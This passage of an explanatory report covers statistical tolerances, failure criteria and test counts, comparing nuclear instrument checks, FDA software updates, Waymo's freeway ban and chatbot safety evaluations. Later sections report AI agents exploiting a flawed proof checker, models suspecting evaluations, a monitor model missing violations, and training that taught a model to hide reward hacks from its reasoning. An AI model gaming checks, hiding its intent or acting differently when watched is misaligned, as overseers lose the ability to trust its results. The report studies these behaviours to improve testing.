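About one in 20 tests of a healthy instrument will fall outside a 95% band, so a single small excess is weak evidence of a fault. The NRC draft told staff to look for movements that are either very large or unusually frequent. If the tests are independent, both results will fall outside the band in only about one in 400 pairs of consecutive tests of a healthy instrument.

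The tolerance may also be wrong. Engineers often estimate drift from limited data, and if many healthy instruments fall outside the band, their estimate may be too low. In unissued replies to public comments, an NRC staff member argued that plants should re-examine the calculation as well as the equipment. Widening the band is easier than repairing an instrument, so plants may be tempted to do it just to reduce alarms. New data on healthy instruments would be needed to justify the change.

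The choice of reference value also affects false alarms. Measuring a switch's deviation from its target is simpler than measuring it from the reading at the last test, but the technician may have left the switch up to 3.90 psi from the target. If technicians are equally likely to leave switches anywhere in that range, measuring from the target roughly doubles the false alarms at Grand Gulf, from 46 to 95 per 1,000 tests. The same staff member informally estimated that false alarms would increase by about 250% and that detection of real faults would fall by less than 10%.

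The NRC never adopted the 5% false-alarm rate from its 2014 draft. In its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021), the agency explained that it had replaced the draft's positions and endorsed the ISA standard without exceptions. GE-Hitachi's method still uses two standard deviations, which is nearly equivalent to a 5% rate.

### Run-to-run variation in AI tests

The TSTF exempted purely digital components from the as-found check because their results should not change between tests except through errors in the test equipment. A language model's test results do vary, mainly because it chooses words partly at random, even though it is also digital and its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same until somebody changes them.

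A model's answers can still vary when the randomness in how it picks words is switched off. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave an open model the same prompt 1,000 times with this randomness off and received 80 different answers. They explain in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that a server processes requests in groups of varying size. This slightly changes the rounding in the calculations, and a tiny difference can change a word.

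The developer can measure the variation by running the same version several times on the same test. For example, repeated runs might show that the chatbot that refused 985 of 1,000 harmful requests always refuses 980 of them, always answers 10, and refuses the other 10 about half the time. Only those last 10 requests would cause variation between runs. The standard deviation would be √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.6 requests, which is 0.16 percentage points.

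This is less than half of the 0.4 points calculated earlier for 1,000 independent requests. The larger figure also includes the variation from which requests were sampled for the test, which is absent when the developer reuses the same requests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a particular set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is harder to estimate.

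The developer needs both figures for the same reason the plant needs two estimates of uncertainty. The developer should use the larger figure to tell the public how often the chatbot refuses requests of this kind. It should use the smaller one to check whether the chatbot has changed since the last test, because the larger one would hide real changes.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With 20 runs, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 1.5 times. A 95/95 interval has to allow for this uncertainty, so it extends about 5.1 estimated standard deviations on each side of the average after five runs, but only 2.8 after 20. The extra width is reasonable for a public claim about safety, but in a test for changes it would let more faults through, so it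 is better to do more runs.

### Setting a tolerance for an unchanged model

With an estimate of the variation, *s*, the developer can set a tolerance for the difference between two averages:

T = 2 × √(s²/k₁ + s²/k₂)

Here k₁ is the number of runs used to set the reference value and k₂ is the number in the new test. If *s* is 0.16 points and the developer uses ten runs for the reference and five for the new test, the tolerance is about 0.18 points. The one-point tolerance from the chatbot example in the first section is more than five times as wide. It would pass a fall from 98.5% to 97.8%, which repeated runs of the same chatbot would practically never produce.

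Such a narrow tolerance makes sense when nobody intended to change the chatbot. A fall of 0.7 points might mean that somebody edited its instructions, a filter stopped working, or the hosting company switched to a compressed copy of the model. The seven extra answers may not be very harmful in themselves, but the developer should want to know what caused them.

Many developers use another AI model to grade the answers, and this grader is part of the test equipment. If it grades every run afresh, *s* already includes its random errors, and adding them again would make the band too wide. Replacing the grader with a stricter or more lenient one shifts all the scores. The developer can account for this shift by having the new grader mark the stored answers from the reference runs.

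The accident allowance also has a counterpart in AI testing, which is the discrepancy between the test and actual use. If the developer estimates this discrepancy at up to 3 points, that is a good reason to be cautious about the chatbot's safety, but it does not justify dismissing a fall of 2.5 points on the same 1,000 requests as "within the uncertainty". Whatever the test leaves out was missing both times, so it cannot explain the fall.

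Here too, the tolerance band should have both an upper and a lower limit. If the refusal rate jumps from 98.5% to 100%, the chatbot may have started to refuse everything, or the testing software may be counting empty replies as refusals, even though the change looks like an improvement.

Developers usually run many tests at once, which increases the number of false alarms. With 20 independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will flag a healthy model. Most AI tests are easy to repeat, whereas nuclear technicians' measurements of drift over two years are harder to repeat. The developer can therefore rerun a flagged test with many more repetitions and judge it against a correspondingly narrower tolerance, instead of widening every band.

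### Comparing two versions on the same questions

A new version will almost always differ from the old one, so the developer needs to know by how much. The most efficient way is to give both versions the same questions and look at those where the results differ.

Suppose the old version refuses 985 of the 1,000 requests and the new one refuses 977, a fall of 0.8 points. If the developer treats these as two unrelated samples, the margin of error is 1.2 points, so the fall could easily be chance. But suppose the two versions give the same result on 988 requests. Of the other 12, the new version answers 10 that the old one refused, and refuses 2 that the old one answered. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Comparing the versions request by request reduces the margin of error to about 0.7 points, so the new version is probably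 worse.

Evan Miller of the AI company Anthropic recommends this paired method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Leading models tend to do badly on the same questions, and Miller reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between their scores on individual questions. At a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between two models' scores, as doubling the number of questions would.

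Miller also warns against treating related questions as independent. A test of 1,000 requests might consist of 100 basic requests, each worded in ten ways. A model that answers one wording will probably answer several others, so the test provides less information than 1,000 unrelated requests would. Miller found that accounting for such groups more than tripled the standard error on some popular tests.

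The usual error-bar formulas also fail on small tests. They rely on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova, 2025) shows that these formulas make the error bars too narrow when there are few questions. In the extreme case, a model that refuses all 50 requests in a test gets an error bar of zero, which implies certainty that it would never answer one. The paper recommends other methods, including Bayesian intervals, which handle small samples better.

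### How much worse may a new version be?

A developer replacing an old version with a new one may accept a small loss on one test because the new version is better in other ways. The largest loss allowed is called the non-inferiority margin, a term from drug trials, where a new drug may be slightly less effective than an existing one but cheaper or easier to take.

To pass a non-inferiority test, the new version's loss must be smaller than the margin even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. In the example above, the measured loss was 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to about 1.5. With a margin of 2 points, the new version passes even though it is probably worse than the old one.

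A developer who looks only for a statistically significant fall can pass a bad model by running a small, noisy test. A non-inferiority test requires the developer to show that the new version is not unacceptably worse, so noise makes it harder to pass. With only 300 requests and the same proportions of refusals, the interval would extend just beyond a loss of 2 points and the version would fail.

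Run-to-run variation shows how small a loss can be detected, but it can't determine the margin, which is the largest loss that is acceptable. For drugs, the margin depends on how much good the existing treatment does. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) says a common choice is to preserve at least half of that benefit. If the old drug prevents 40 deaths per 1,000 patients compared with a placebo, the new one might be allowed to prevent as few as 20.

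The chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a placebo, and a margin that looks small may not be. If the refusal rate is 98.5%, a loss of 2 points would more than double the number of harmful requests answered, from 15 to 35 per 1,000. For rare failures, a margin is clearer when expressed as a change in the failure rate.

### Bio-creep

A margin that is acceptable for one update may allow too large a loss over ten. Suppose a diagnostic program is 90% accurate, and each update may be up to 2 percentage points less accurate than the version it replaces. After ten updates that each lose 2 points, the accuracy is 70%. Every update met the rule, but nobody would have approved the last version as a replacement for the first. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

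A proper non-inferiority test makes that sequence unlikely. An update whose true loss equals the margin passes only about 2.5% of the time, because the whole 95% interval has to lie inside the margin. If the company only checks that the measured loss is under 2 points, the same update passes about half the time. The proper test still allows a slower decline. With the precision of the paired chatbot test, an update that truly loses 1 point passes about four times in five, and ten such updates lose 10 points in total.

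If a company tests enough bad updates, some will pass by luck. If it chooses the best of many candidates using the same test data, the winner's score will also be partly luck. Assuming independent errors, the best of 20 equally good candidates scores on average 1.9 standard deviations above its true level. If the standard deviation is 0.4 points, this adds about 0.7 points, which could hide a real loss.

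Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied these effects in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2021). They considered a company that keeps proposing new versions of a medical program as patient data accumulate, and an automatic policy for deciding which to approve. They treated each decision as a statistical test and compared policies in simulations.

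Some of the policies were simple rules that do not control the error rate over a long series of updates. The researchers also designed two policies that do. One limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limits bad approvals as a proportion of all approvals, along with a similar proportion for the versions used as benchmarks. Both policies combine three techniques:

- **Alpha-investing** gives the company a budget for statistical errors. Each test spends part of the budget, and a successful one earns some back.
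- **Group-sequential testing** lets the company check the results several times as data arrive, with stricter thresholds to compensate for the extra chances to pass.
- **Gate-keeping** puts the comparisons in order, so that a new version must pass one before it can go on to the next.

In the simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under the policies without error control. The two new policies limited it and still approved most of the useful updates. This is good evidence that the approval rule can cause bio-creep even when the company is careful. It is weaker evidence about how the policies would work in hospitals, because the researchers assumed that the patients and the source of the data stay the same, while a real hospital may buy a new scanner or start to treat older patients.

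### Comparing with the original version

The simplest way to keep small losses from adding up across updates is to compare every version with the original. If the original is 90% accurate and the margin is 2 points, no later version may fall below 88%. Similarly, a technician resets a switch to its target instead of leaving it where it has drifted.

If updates are compared only with the original version, they can still pass after losing much of an earlier improvement. The table below shows a hypothetical program whose accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and then falls by 1.5 points with each update. The figures are true accuracies, without measurement error. The comparison with the previous version assumes that the company released every earlier update.

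| Version | Accuracy | Compared with previous version | Compared with original | Compared with best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – | – | – |
| Update 1 | 93% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Update 2 | 95% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Update 3 | 93.5% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Update 4 | 92% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Update 5 | 90.5% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Update 6 | 89% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
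| Update 7 | 87.5% | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Comparing each update with the previous version never stops the decline, and comparing it with the original stops the decline only after the program has lost everything it gained. Comparing it with the best version so far protects the improvements, but a version can score best partly through luck, and a company would then reject good updates for failing to match that score. Feng, Emerson and Simon dealt with this by testing against previously approved versions while controlling errors across all the comparisons.

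The company should run the old version again on current data instead of relying on its old score. Suppose the old version scored 90% at release but would score only 84% on today's patients, who have more complicated illnesses. An update that scores 87% today looks 3 points worse than the old score, but it is 3 points better than the old version on the same patients. If patients instead become easier to diagnose, a worse program could match the old score.

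Another remedy is to divide the permitted loss among the updates. If the total may not exceed 2 points over ten updates, each may lose 0.2 points. But measuring a loss one-tenth the size with the same relative precision takes about 100 times as many cases, which few hospitals could collect for every update. Comparing each update with the original doesn't require these extra cases because the margin stays at 2 points.

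### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

The FDA normally reviews a significant change to a medical device before the company can sell the new version. This works better for hip implants than for software that could improve every few months. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes future changes and how it will test them. If the company follows the plan, it does not need a new review for each change.

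The FDA explained what it expects from AI companies in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024). In a plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol includes the acceptance criteria, and a company that cannot meet them should not release the update under the plan.

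Two parts of the assessment are relevant to bio-creep. The company should compare the device after each planned change with the original device, and it should consider the combined effect of all the changes. A company that planned ten updates with a permitted loss of 2 points each would therefore have to discuss a possible total loss of 20 points before the FDA authorised the first update.

The law also limits how losses in performance can pass from one product to another. Many US devices reach the market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. (For a new type of device with no suitable predicate, the agency may instead use a fixed performance goal.) If the predicate has a change control plan, a company must compare its new product with the version from before the planned changes, so a version that has declined through several updates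 cannot become the standard for the next product. However, the new product may later serve as a predicate, so performance could still decline more slowly across a chain of products.

Under the FDA guidance, each company proposes its own criteria, and the agency decides whether they suit the device. The guidance sets no general margin or maximum total loss. The company writes its assessment before the updates exist, so the assessment can only predict their combined effect. If the protocol then requires each finished update to match only the version it replaces, losses can still add up across updates. To prevent this, the protocol must require testing every update against the original device on the same recent patients.

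## Failure criteria and how many tests they need

A company can use the methods above to show that a program has not become worse, but it needs a failure criterion to show that the program was good enough in the first place. A criterion such as "the car must not hit anyone" is too vague to test until someone decides which contacts count and on which roads, whether one contact is enough to fail the car, and how sure the tester has to be.

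### Four choices

The table shows how a regulator might settle each of these for a self-driving car. "Strict" means guarding against a missed fault.

| Choice | Strict version | Realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Coming within one second of a collision | A collision that a competent driver would have avoided |
| Conditions | The hardest situations the car may meet | A random sample of ordinary driving |
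| Single or aggregate | One event fails the car | The rate of events must stay below a limit |
| Confidence | The pessimistic end of the uncertainty range must meet the limit | The measured rate must meet the limit, with the uncertainty stated separately |

The choice of which events count as failures can change the result. US operators of driverless cars must report any physical contact with a vehicle, a person or property. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, examined 736 crash reports and estimated that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of the crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Counting only those crashes cuts the total by more than three quarters for the same cars and miles.

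A stricter failure criterion is not always better. UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it uses a simulated skilled driver to determine which collisions qualify. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) ran four simulated drivers through traffic situations that drones had filmed on German motorways, such as a slower car cutting in. They repeated each situation with ten starting gaps and applied three criteria. The first forbade collisions, the second coming within one second of a collision at current speeds, and the third situations that only very hard braking could resolve. Two of the drivers follow the regulation's own rules, and both often failed the two stricter criteria.

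The regulation's model of a careful human driver reacts 0.6 seconds after the time to collision drops below two seconds. By then about 1.4 seconds remain, and the brakes need another 0.6 seconds to reach full force, so this driver may come within a second of a collision and still avoid it. The one-second criterion also missed some simulated collisions. The researchers calculated the time to collision only when the other car was in front, so they had no value for collisions in which a car cut in and struck the side.

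The conditions matter just as much. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set both the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold. For a chatbot, that range should include different wordings of the same request. They cite experiments in which minor prompt changes switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. A developer who tries one wording per request is therefore using a laxer criterion than one who tries ten and counts a failure if the model complies with any of them.

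A system fails a single-event criterion if the event happens once, and an aggregate criterion if events happen too often, for example more than one injury crash per million miles. An aggregate criterion requires enough tests to measure the rate, and that number depends on the limit and the confidence required.

### Tests without a failure

The simplest test allows no failures at all. Suppose a system fails each test with probability *p*, independently of the other tests. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a system this bad should get through at most 5% of the time:

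(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 5%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, so the tester needs 59 tests. For 1% the result is 298.1, which means 299 tests, and for 0.1% it is 2,994.2, which means 2,995. A tester who is willing to accept one or two failures needs more tests for the same confidence:

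| Failure rate to rule out | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

For a low failure rate *p*, the zero-failure formula gives roughly 3/*p* tests at 95% confidence. Demonstrating the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra tests. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 tests at 95% confidence and 459 at 99%.

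A model that refuses all 50 harmful requests in a small test could still have a failure rate of 5.8%, because a model with that rate would refuse all 50 one time in 20. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that Carbon, a Google model for programming and security work, resisted every attack in a benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in text. Its predecessor, Argon, failed against 0.7% of the attacks. The article doesn't give the number of attacks, so the result is hard to interpret. If the attacks were independent, a model no better than Argon would resist 300 in a row about 12% of the time. Carbon would have to resist 427 in a row for Google to rule out Argon's rate with 95% confidence.

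The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests. A system that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what share of the systems developers submit are bad. If almost all of them are bad, most of those that pass will be bad systems that passed by chance.

A criterion that allows no failures often rejects systems that meet the limit. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, fails the 299-test criterion 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system must fail only about once in 5,800 tests, a rate 58 times lower than the limit. Running more tests and allowing a few failures rejects fewer good systems. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure, but a 97% chance of passing 628 tests with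 at most two. A system with a failure rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing under either rule.

The count has to start again after a repair. If a chatbot fails the 200th of 299 tests and the developer fixes it and runs only the remaining 99, the total includes 199 passes by the unrepaired version. Rerunning all 299 only partly solves the problem, because the developer made the repair with one of those tests in mind. The developer therefore needs new tests from the same source.

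Testers can sometimes run fewer tests if they measure how close each one came to failing. Levy and Perl recommend a tool called RoMA, which makes many small random changes to an input and records how strongly the network favours the best wrong answer each time. It then fits a bell curve to these scores and calculates the chance of a failure from the curve's tail. In small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the results were within 1% of exact calculations. Unlike the zero-failure formula, however, this method assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, and a curve can fit most of the scores and still be wrong in the tail, where the failures are. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption is sometimes false, and give language models with random typing errors as an example.

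### The 59 computer runs

Nuclear engineers who do a best-estimate analysis often run their computer model 59 times to get a 95/95 bound. For each run, the analyst draws the inputs at random from their ranges, and the highest of the 59 peak temperatures becomes the bound.

This number comes from the same formula. Here a "failure" is a run that lands above the true 95th percentile of the model's results. The analyst doesn't know where that percentile is, but wants to be 95% sure of getting at least one run above it. Each run has a 95% chance of landing below it, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. The chance that at least one lands above it is therefore 95.15%, and when one does, the highest result is high enough to cover 95% of the model's results. With 58 runs the confidence would be only 94.9%.

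Engineers call this Wilks' method, after the statistician Samuel Wilks. It is especially useful because the number of runs doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or on how many inputs are uncertain, so a model with 40 uncertain inputs needs the same 59 runs as a model with four.

The bound is usually higher than it needs to be, because the highest of 59 results lies on average at about the 98th percentile. With 93 runs, an analyst can instead use the second-highest result, which is slightly closer to the 95th percentile on average and varies less between sets of runs.

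### Why AI tests often break the assumptions

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the conditions in which people will use the system. The nuclear analyst can make the computer runs independent by drawing the inputs at random. AI developers often reword the same few requests instead, so Miller's warning about related questions also applies here. If 300 tests consist of 30 requests in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of a request succeed or fail together, a perfect score rules out only failure rates above 9.5%, whereas 300 independent tests would rule out rates above 1%.

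Tests can also influence each other. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 AI agents. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and let them share a library of what they had learned. The agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and a way to exploit it spread through the library. Over the next 27 minutes, agents began to "solve" the remaining problems with invalid proofs.

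Of the agents, 9% exploited the flaw deliberately, another 5% did so after some initial resistance, 24% refused, and 62% never noticed it. All the cheating followed from one discovery, so for estimating a failure rate the experiment was closer to one test than to 100. The combined 14% therefore shouldn't be taken as the rate at which an agent of this kind cheats. If nobody had found the flaw, the number of agents that cheated might have been zero.

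Many tests also differ from actual use in ways that the model can detect. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real work with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. These figures don't show that the models behaved better when they were suspicious. But a model that does behave better when it suspects a test could pass 2,995 tests without a failure and still fail more than once in 1,000 real tasks.

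Deliberate misuse violates the assumption even more, because an attacker looks for requests that work instead of drawing them at random. Levy and Perl therefore limit their certificate to failures that arise by chance.

The formula also holds only if every failure is detected. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, monitored another. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it could also read the other model's full reasoning. If a monitor misses 19% of failures at random, a tester needs 369 tests instead of 299 to rule out a failure rate of 1%, and if it misses 51%, the tester needs 610. If the monitor always misses the same kind of failure, no number of tests can rule out failures of that kind.

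### Waymo on city streets and freeways

Waymo, the leading US driverless taxi operator, reported in September 2026 that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives the difference as 841 crashes over 271 million miles, which implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers. The human figure is Waymo's own estimate and includes a correction for unreported crashes. However, the IIHS researchers independently found an 81% reduction over an earlier 50 million miles.

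On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". On November 5, three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. On November 6, another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo said that the construction-zone incident involved no injuries or collisions, and it also paused its freeway rides in other states.

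Waymo passed an aggregate criterion and failed one that was close to a single-event criterion. The results are compatible, partly because they concern different roads. Waymo's 82% figure covers only city streets, so it is not evidence about how the cars behave on a closed freeway.

Even if the figure had included freeways, the problem would barely have changed it. If five construction workers had been injured in five separate crashes, Waymo's total would have risen from about 185 to 190, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to about 81.5%. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a related objection in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), arguing that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases.

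Averages can also hide differences between places. The IIHS found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below the human rate overall, but only 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo would meet a criterion of "safer than human drivers on average" but not one of "measurably safer in every city".

The regulator also has good reason to take a single failure by a driverless car more seriously than one by a human, because the cars in a fleet run the same software. When one car misreads a closure, others may do the same. Three cars entered the same construction zone, which suggests a common cause. The regulator should perhaps count this as one failure rather than three, but the whole fleet could repeat it.

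The argument against a pure single-event criterion is that it ignores how often things go right. Human drivers also enter construction zones by mistake, and a state that applied this criterion to them would have to ban them all after one such incident. Incidents also become more numerous as a fleet grows. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, even though its crash rate per mile was falling. If passengers switch from Waymo to human drivers who crash more often, a ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. Data from city streets can't settle whether that would be true for freeways.

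The DMV did not act on the first incident. Waymo had paused its freeway rides in May after similar failures. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and later resumed the service. The DMV stressed that the November incidents came after these corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Its criterion therefore seems to have been that a known and dangerous failure must not recur after a fix. This is easier to defend than a rule that acts on a single mistake, because a recurrence shows that the company misunderstood the cause or failed to remove it.

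To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its latest corrections work. The zero-failure formula gives an idea of how many tests this could take. Ruling out a rate of one incursion per 100 closures with 95% confidence would take 299 closures without an incursion, and ruling out one per 1,000 would take 2,995. The closures would have to vary, because 299 trips past the same row of cones would be nearly the same test each time. Simulation could supply more cases, but only if it reproduces whatever caused the incursions.

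### A training run that hid its shortcuts

A failure criterion can also go wrong because the event it counts is only a sign of the real problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example that Google found while developing the model. In one training run, a penalty for "reward hacking" accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

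*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. They come from a small run that was not part of any production model.

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that are associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

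A tester who counted only the words would have concluded that the model had improved greatly. Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start and that the number rose by 26%, as the suspicious features did. The model would not have mentioned 112 hacks at the start and about 459 at the end, so unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled while the visible sign fell by more than half.

Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning. The model still mentioned hacks about as often as before, which supports the explanation that the penalty caused the silence. One small run at Google would be weak evidence by itself, but OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had reported the same effect. When OpenAI penalised "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intent.

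The penalty removed signs of shortcuts from the model's reasoning without stopping the shortcuts. The reasoning was useful for detecting them as long as training did not reward the model for changing it. A developer who wants to use a sign of failure in a test should therefore keep it out of training and check it against something harder to fake. For shortcuts, that means examining the finished solution, for instance to see whether a program solves the problem or only recognises the test cases.

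### Criteria that everything fails or everything passes

Suppose a tester sends 300 independent harmful requests to a good chatbot that answers 0.5% of such requests and to a bad one that answers 3%. The number of failures allowed determines whether the test distinguishes the two.

| Failures allowed | Chance that the good chatbot passes | Chance that the bad chatbot passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | about 0.01% |
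| 3 | 93% | 2% |
| 9 | almost 100% | 59% |
| 15 | almost 100% | 98% |

A criterion that allows no failures usually rejects the good chatbot along with the bad one. If every available system fails, the company still has to choose one, and will do so on some other basis, perhaps by granting exceptions. The criterion also can't detect further degradation, because a system that already fails will still fail after it gets worse.

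"No failures ever" has a further problem if nobody sets the number of tests. A system that fails once in 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of passing 100 tests but only a 5% chance of passing 30,000. The rule therefore favours the developer who tests least. A company that searches hard for failures and publishes them will look worse than a competitor that barely tested its system.

When a criterion is so lax that everything passes, the results look reassuring but contain almost no information. With 15 failures allowed, the bad chatbot could double its failure rate from 1.5% to 3% and still pass nearly every time. The checker in the DeepMind experiment was lax in a different way, because it would accept an invalid proof from an agent that had learned the trick. A perfect score on all 71 problems would therefore have been no evidence of mathematical ability.

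Testers can look for both problems by trying the criterion on systems they already know to be safe or unsafe. A driving test should pass the simulated careful driver from the UN regulation in most situations where a collision is avoidable, and it should fail the same driver with a reaction time of three seconds. A chatbot test should fail a copy of the chatbot with its safety filters switched off, if the filters make a real difference. If the weakened copy passes too, the developer needs harder requests or a stricter limit.

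## Response-time limits

Some failures are correct responses that come too late. To find out how late is too late, an engineer takes the time from the start of the hazard to the harm, subtracts the time that the protective action needs to work, and subtracts a margin for uncertainty:

response-time limit = time to harm − time for the action − margin

Some accidents cause harm faster than others, so a response-time limit that is strict enough for a slow accident may be too lax for a fast one.

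### Reactor protection channels

At Grand Gulf, the safety analysis assumes that the pressure switch trips at 1,095 psig, and the illustrative safety limit is 1,325 psig. If the pressure rises by a steady 60 psi per second in an accident, it takes 3.8 seconds to go from the trip point to the safety limit. If the control rods need 2.5 seconds to stop the rise and the engineer keeps 0.8 seconds in reserve, the sensor, trip unit and relays have about half a second to act.

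A delay in this channel has the same effect as a higher setting. When pressure rises at 60 psi per second, a channel that is 0.2 seconds slower allows another 12 psi, which is most of the 14 psi Entergy left as extra room. An ordinary calibration would not detect the delay, because the technician changes the pressure slowly and records only the pressure at which the switch trips.

Temperature sensors have a similar problem. A resistance thermometer, whose electrical resistance changes with temperature, often sits in a metal sleeve. If a gap opens between the two, heat takes longer to reach the thermometer. The reading is still correct at a constant temperature, but during a steady rise it lags by roughly the rate of the rise multiplied by the thermometer's time constant, a measure of how slowly it responds. If the temperature climbs by 2 °F per second and the time constant grows from 4 to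 6 seconds, the lag grows from 8 to 12 °F.

US plants therefore test response times separately. The industry's standard for this is ISA's *Performance Monitoring for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrument Channels in Nuclear Power Plants* (ISA 67.06.01, 2002). When ISA approved the original version in 1980, engineers had little information on how reliable the test methods were and very little data on whether response times got worse. By 2002 they had both, and according to the preface, plants' records showed minimal changes in the response times of protection channels between tests. Researchers who studied how the parts fail also found few ways in which some pressure sensors and electronic modules could slow down.

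As a result, plants reduced periodic response-time testing for certain pressure sensors, modules, logic circuits and relays, and the NRC approved the list of exempt equipment. Resistance thermometers stayed on the test schedule because the research confirmed that they needed it. (Plants also time how long valves take to open and close.)

The case for dropping the tests depends on both kinds of evidence, because stable records alone could mean that a rare fault had not happened yet, and an analysis of failures could miss something the engineers had not thought of. Together they are fairly convincing, although the preface does not specify how small a "minimal" change is, and the plants that supplied the records save money by testing less.

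### Response time on the road

When one car is closing in on another, the time to harm is the time to collision, which is the gap between them divided by the closing speed. UN Regulation 157 uses time to collision in its rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on a motorway while a human stays ready to take over. The original version allowed these systems to drive at up to 60 km/h, mainly in traffic jams, and an amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h, according to *ALKS* by RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

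One rule in the regulation has the same form as the formula above. According to the 2023 text from UNECE, the UN commission responsible for it, an automated car must avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in at constant speed if the time to collision is greater than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here *v* is the closing speed. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² closes the gap by another v²/12 metres before the speeds match, which corresponds to v/12 seconds at the original closing speed. The other 0.35 seconds allow for the response. At a closing speed of 12 m/s, the car must avoid the collision if it has more than 1.35 seconds before impact. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs only 0.75 seconds for braking, so it could take 0.6 seconds to respond and still pass. The regulation limits response and braking together, so a manufacturer can use better brakes to compensate for slower software.

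The time to collision in this rule counts from the moment the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The rule applies only if the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. The system therefore has at least 1.07 seconds between the first visible movement and the last moment to brake.

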